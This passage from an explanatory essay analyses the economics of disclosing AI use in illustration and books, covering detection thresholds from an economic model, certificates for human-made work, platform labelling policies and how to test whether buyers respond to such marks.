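If the chance of detection is q, hiding is worth 10(1 − q) + 3q on average, or 10 − 7q. Disclosure is better only when

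6 > 10 − 7q, so q > 4 / 7 ≈ 57%.

More generally, suppose viewers keep a fraction f of the value after disclosure, and a fraction k of that reduced value after catching a lie. Disclosure is then the better choice when the chance of detection, q, is above (1 − f) / (1 − fk). In the example, this threshold is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. The picture's quality of 10 cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a better picture.

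The result depends heavily on how much viewers mind. Here are some other cases, with the same halving for a lie:

| Situation | Value if disclosed | Value if hidden and caught | Detection needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers hardly mind | 9.4 | 4.7 | 11% |
| The example above | 6 | 3 | 57% |
| Viewers mind a great deal | 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| The site hides declared AI work from most visitors | 1.2 | 0.6 | 94% |

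The top row is close to the average drop when researchers disclosed AI use to readers of stories. If buyers behaved like those readers, even a poor detector would make declaring AI use worthwhile. The bottom row shows the possible effect of a default filter like ArtStation's. If 80% of visitors left it on, and the rest valued a declared AI picture at 60%, its maker would keep 12% of the value (0.2 × 0.6). ArtStation told its users that most people are upfront about AI. That may well be true, but the new default gives them less reason to disclose it.

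In the full model, Wu and colleagues let people choose not to use AI. When AI work is moderately good, people whose audiences mind AI use most make their work by hand, those whose audiences mind it least use AI and say so, and those in between use AI and hide it.

### Checking the model

The 57% rests on the assumption that a lie halves the value of disclosed AI work. Wu and colleagues use a milder figure in their own illustrations, where viewers keep 80% of the discounted value. The illustrator who gets caught then has 4.8 instead of 3, and the necessary chance of detection rises to

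0.4 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.4 / 0.52 ≈ 77%.

Their examples also assume that the platform's detector is right 60% of the time. At that rate, this illustrator would do better to lie, averaging 6.88 compared with 6 for honesty. They cite research in which the best detectors often score below 80%, so even a good detector would make honesty only slightly better than lying.

A platform can make lying unprofitable with a penalty, such as removing the picture or cutting off the illustrator's income from it. A penalty worth about 1.5 of the picture's 10 points would be enough here, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, slightly more than the 0.88 gained by lying. But a platform also earns money from AI work. In the model, once that work becomes good enough, the platform makes the most profit with no penalty.

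At 60% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag 40% of human work, but Wu and colleagues assume that the makers can clear themselves on appeal at no cost. That assumption is unrealistic for artists, because proving authorship, for example by drawing live for a wager, takes time and effort.

They also assume that viewers never suspect a picture that the detector has missed. Suppose instead that general suspicion lowers the value of unlabelled pictures from 10 to 8. Hiding AI use then brings less benefit, and the chance of detection needed in the first example falls to 40%, since 8 − 5q = 6 when q is 0.4. But an honest illustrator who drew the gannet by hand also gets 8 instead of 10.

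The model also leaves out competition. Each person's earnings depend only on their own work, so people who never use AI earn the same with or without a disclosure rule. Wu and colleagues find that disclosure rules reduce creators' total profit, but in the model only people who use AI or would have used it bear that loss. The result is of little help in predicting how a rule would affect human illustrators, whose main complaint is that AI pictures take sales and attention from them. On the stock image site, human sellers lost sales even though AI images carried labels, so a disclosure rule may not protect illustrators' sales.

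Each person in the model makes only one picture. An illustrator with a 20-year career has much more to lose from a single lie, which may be why dishonesty looks more tempting in the model than it does to many professionals.

Platforms can try to catch more undeclared AI use themselves. Since May 2026 YouTube has automatically labelled videos in which it detects significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared. Creators who disagree can change the label, except in a few cases, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools. This lets them correct mistaken labels but also remove accurate ones.

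### What a certificate does to everyone else

The argument for certificates is that they preserve the premium for human-made work when buyers can't otherwise tell who made what. Suppose 100 illustrators sell gannet prints, and 60 draw them while 40 secretly generate them. Buyers would pay £40 for a drawn print and £15 for a generated one, but they can't tell the prints apart, so they offer everyone £30.

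Suppose somebody introduces a certificate. All 60 honest illustrators take it, and so do ten of the others, who don't mind lying. Of the 70 certified prints, 86% are genuine, so buyers offer about £36.40 for each. They offer £15 for each of the rest, all of which are generated. The honest illustrators gain £6.40 a print, even though one certificate in seven is false. A certificate can therefore be useful without perfect verification, provided that sellers of generated prints are less willing to apply than honest illustrators.

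But certificates can hurt honest people who don't have one. If only 30 of the 60 honest illustrators apply, along with the same ten liars, certified prints sell for £33.75 each. Half of the 60 remaining prints are genuine, and buyers offer £27.50 for each of them. The 30 honest illustrators without a certificate therefore earn £2.50 less per print than they did before the scheme. They may not have heard of it, may dislike showing identity papers to a website, or may feel insulted at being asked.

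The Guild's mark costs a novelist at most $10 for a title that may sell for years, so cost is a weak objection for books. A similar fee per picture would be a greater burden for illustrators. One who draws 60 pictures a year would pay $600, and many of those pictures might earn little.

### Where to draw the line

Organisations disagree about how much AI use is too much. An illustrator might draw a gannet and use AI in Photoshop to fill in the sky. ArtStation would presumably class the picture as a mixture of human and AI work. Comic-Con, the American fan convention, would reject it from its art show, which now excludes material that AI created "either partially or wholly". 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* reports that the organisers adopted this wording within 24 hours of artists complaining about a more permissive policy. Under a rule like the Guild's, the answer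 would depend on whether the sky is a trivial part of the picture.

A strict rule is easy to state, but it treats the illustrator who used AI only for the sky like someone who typed a one-sentence prompt. It also encourages people to hide small uses that few buyers would mind. A looser rule such as the Guild's allows more people to qualify, but it leaves them to decide which uses are too minor to count, and honest people will probably judge their own use more strictly than dishonest people will.

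ArtStation's middle category is a sensible compromise, but it is too broad. A human-made picture with an AI-generated sky and an AI-generated picture with a few repainted feathers could carry the same declaration. In the story experiments, readers who learned only that a person had written "with" an AI model lowered their ratings about as much as readers who were told the model had written the story alone. A "mixed" label may therefore attract most of the stigma of a full AI label, unless it includes a description of what the AI did.

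A standard based on whose hand did the work also allows human-made copies of AI-generated images. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls this practice "human washing". A painter who copies a generated gannet in oils can truthfully say that a person painted it. The buyer gets real brushwork and labour, but not the painter's own idea of a gannet, which some buyers want.

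### Whether buyers respond to the marks

There seems to be no published test of whether the Human Authored mark, or any similar one, changes sales. The closest evidence, from experiments in which researchers labelled the work themselves, is mixed. People were more willing to say they would buy pictures labelled as human-made when they saw them alongside pictures labelled as AI-made. But readers offered about the same amount of money to finish reading a story whether they thought ChatGPT or a well-known author had written it.

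A certificate also differs from a researcher's label because shoppers have to notice, understand and believe it. Some may not wonder whether AI wrote a book until they see a logo certifying that a person did, and the logo could then make them suspicious of every book without one.

An online bookshop could cheaply test whether a human-made mark increases sales by showing it to a random half of the visitors to a book's page and comparing how many in each half buy. If 2% of visitors normally buy and the mark raised that to 2.2%, the shop would need about 80,000 visitors in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for most novels, but a shop could pool several hundred of them. It should also count sales of unmarked books, since a mark that only moved readers from one human author to another would do little for authors as a whole.
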